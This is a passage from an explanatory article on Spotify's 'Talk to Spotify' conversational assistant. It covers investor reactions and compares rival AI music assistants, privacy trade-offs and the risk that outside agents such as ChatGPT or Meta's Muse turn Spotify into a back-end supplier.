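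Spotify is also considering spreading the cost by letting other companies use the AI tools it built for its own engineers. Söderström called the possible revenue "option value" and declined to forecast it.

**How investors have reacted.** *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that analysts were already pressing Spotify in April on how it justified rising computing costs. By October they seemed more relaxed. The shares rose by as much as 10% on the morning of the third-quarter results, even though earnings per share were €2.48, against a Wall Street forecast of €2.84 (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*).

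Spotify also reported faster advertising growth, beat its own subscriber forecast and promised slower cost growth. Any of these could have moved the price, so the jump isn't good evidence that investors favour conversational AI. The stock was still about 15% lower than a year before. Ian Moore, an analyst at Bernstein Research, praised the results but said the big test was still to come, according to dpa-AFX's *Spotify will auch mit lukrativen Hörbüchern weiter stark wachsen* (2026). The important question for him is when spending on advertising, cloud computing and AI will return to normal and profits will benefit.

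### Other ways to talk to a music service

Listeners who want to ask for music in ordinary words have several alternatives to Talk to Spotify, some of which also play music from Spotify.

Subscribers can connect their Spotify accounts to ChatGPT, Claude or Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. The ChatGPT connection came first, in October 2025. On an earnings call that autumn, Spotify presented it as a way to make personalised playlists from natural-language requests, according to StatementDog's *Spotify Technology SA (SPOT) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

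Muse does more with the link. *Spotify just gave Meta Muse the keys to your music* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an agent that can control playback, save tracks, build playlists and check the listener's calendar to start the right music or podcast at the right time. Muse also works with email, payments, health apps and shopping. Talk to Spotify can play something for a run when asked, but the listener would have to tell it when the run starts.

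Google, Amazon and Apple offer similar features. YouTube Music's Ask Music turns a description into a radio station. In November 2025, Amazon added Alexa+, the generative version of its voice assistant, to the Amazon Music app, where it can play music and answer questions about it. Apple's nearest equivalent is Playlist Playground, released in spring 2026, which makes a playlist from a written description. Siri handles spoken commands. The table describes these three at launch or in early 2026, and any of them may have changed since.

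| Choice | Listening history | Playback | Price | Markets | Who gets the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to Spotify | Answers questions about it | Plays, queues, saves and controls other devices | Part of Premium | US, Ireland and Sweden | Spotify, and presumably its model suppliers in part |
| Spotify through ChatGPT, Claude or Muse | Spotify can use it to choose music | Varies; Muse can play, save and schedule | Needs a Spotify account and one with the assistant | Varies; the ChatGPT link opened in 145 countries | The assistant's company, then Spotify |
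| Studio by Spotify Labs | Unclear; keeps its own memory on the device | Plays, searches and makes playlists | Unclear | Unclear | Spotify and an outside AI provider, which may not train on it |
| YouTube Music, Ask Music | Draws on Google's record of the listener | Starts a station | Part of a paid plan | Began in the US | Google |
| Amazon Music with Alexa+ | Draws on Amazon's record | Plays in the app and on Echo speakers | Alexa+ comes with Prime in the US | Began in the US | Amazon |
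| Apple Music, Playlist Playground | Unclear | Makes a playlist; Siri controls playback | Part of Apple Music | Unclear | Apple |

Monthly prices change too often to be a good basis for choosing. Apple announced an increase for Apple Music in July 2026, and Spotify has been raising its prices too.

For most people, the second column should probably decide which assistant to use. Someone with ten years of plays on Spotify can't move them to YouTube Music and ask when they first heard a song. They can export their listening history, but a rival has no obvious reason to import it. A new subscriber has no such history and could reasonably pick whichever assistant works with the speakers they already own.

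Spotify subscribers outside the three launch countries can choose between an outside assistant and the app's older features, such as Prompted Playlist. Prompted Playlist is likely to be better for requests that depend on years of listening. An outside assistant is more useful when the request starts outside Spotify, such as when someone planning a dinner party in ChatGPT wants music to go with the menu. TechRadar's writer used the ChatGPT link to find a half-remembered song, which is a task general chatbots do well.

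Söderström told investors in August that Talk to Spotify answered questions about music, podcasts and books better than any LLM. His examples were who played in which band, when an artist is touring and what a song is about, but he offered no test results. Since Spotify relies partly on outside companies' models, any advantage would have to come from what it adds to them, such as song credits, tour dates and podcast transcripts. An advantage is plausible for tour dates, which change weekly, but less plausible for the meaning of a famous song, which any good chatbot can look up on the web.

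A request is more private when fewer companies receive it. A request typed into Muse gives Meta the words, and the calendar entry that prompted them, before Spotify receives anything. A request to Talk to Spotify goes first to Spotify, which already holds the user's listening history. The Spotify app is therefore the better choice for people who don't want to share their plans with another technology company, although Spotify's own terms allow it to do a good deal with their data.

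### Who owns the conversation

The links to outside assistants raise a worry for Spotify as well as its users. If people get used to asking ChatGPT for music, they may stop opening Spotify. ChatGPT would then collect the information about what they want and why, and Spotify would only supply the sound. AlphaSense summarises the fear as Spotify becoming a "back-end commodity".

Spotify faces this danger because the big streaming services license largely the same songs. An assistant that can play "something dreamy" from Spotify could play it from Apple Music instead, and many listeners wouldn't hear a difference. Spotify is the first major music service to connect to Muse. If its competitors also connect, Meta could choose between them, favour whichever paid most, or ask Spotify for better terms.

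Söderström rejects this. In October he said that "Spotify is now an agent" that people can talk to, question and instruct inside the app. Yildirim (2026), in *Spotify Claims It Is 'Unusually Well-Positioned' for an Agentic AI Takeover*, reports that Söderström wants outside agents to be another way into Spotify while the company keeps its direct relationship with listeners. In Yildirim's example, a user asks an assistant for a running playlist based on their history, and Spotify's own systems handle the request and provide the music.

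The links probably also give Spotify some data, because it can see which songs people keep or skip after a request from ChatGPT. ChatGPT presumably receives much less data about what happens after the music starts.

The outside company presumably also pays for most of the conversation. If someone discusses their mood with Claude for ten minutes and then asks for a playlist, Anthropic runs the language model throughout, and Spotify pays only to find the tracks. If conversations are expensive to run, Spotify might be happy for another company to host the long ones.

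Spotify receives the request for "a calm playlist for this evening", but not the ten minutes of conversation about the bad day that led to it. A year earlier, Söderström had called this kind of language very valuable because it gives Spotify information it can't get from skips and plays. A link therefore gives Spotify more data if the person wouldn't otherwise have asked it for anything, but less if they would have asked in the app. Spotify doesn't seem to have published figures showing which happens more often.

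A lot also depends on how detailed the assistant's request is. Compare two messages that an assistant could send for the same run:

- **"Find 40 minutes of upbeat music this person will like."** Spotify needs its record of the listener and its recommender to answer well, and another service without that record would do worse.
- **"Play these 12 songs in this order."** The assistant has already made every interesting decision, and any service with the songs will do.

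The arrangement currently looks like the first kind, since EconoTimes reports that Spotify still selects the audio. But language models can already name songs from memory, and an assistant that has handled someone's music for two years will have its own record of their taste. Moving to the second kind of request would require only that the assistant's maker decide to do it and that Spotify's terms allow it.

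Spotify also argues in its third-quarter release that entertainment is different from the chores people hand to agents. The AZB's *Spotify Reports Third-Quarter 2026 Earnings as Premium Subscribers Reach 306 Million* (2026) reports Söderström as saying that people want to hear a song, not read a summary of it, and that automation could leave them more free time to listen. This explains why AI agents won't make music streaming pointless, but it doesn't show that Spotify will choose the music. People often hand over that choice, and Spotify built the DJ and Discover Weekly for those who do.

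Spotify's best protection against other assistants is probably its record of what people listen to, along with their habit of opening the app. Spotify says more than 100 million subscribers use it on over 20 days a month, and it holds their playlists, saved songs and followed artists. An assistant would have to be much more convenient to draw them away. Talk to Spotify removes one reason to leave, because listeners can say "make it more upbeat" in the app instead of asking Muse.

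The protection is weaker where people don't look at a screen. Someone using Meta's smart glasses or a kitchen speaker talks to the device's own assistant first. If Spotify refused to connect to these assistants, it would lose that listening. It has chosen to connect and accept that another company receives the request first, which seems the better choice while competitors are free to connect too.

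Investors would learn much more than they did from the October share price if they knew how much listening now starts in outside assistants and whether people open Spotify less often after linking their accounts. Growth in total subscribers doesn't measure either, because a listener who never opens the app still pays for Premium.
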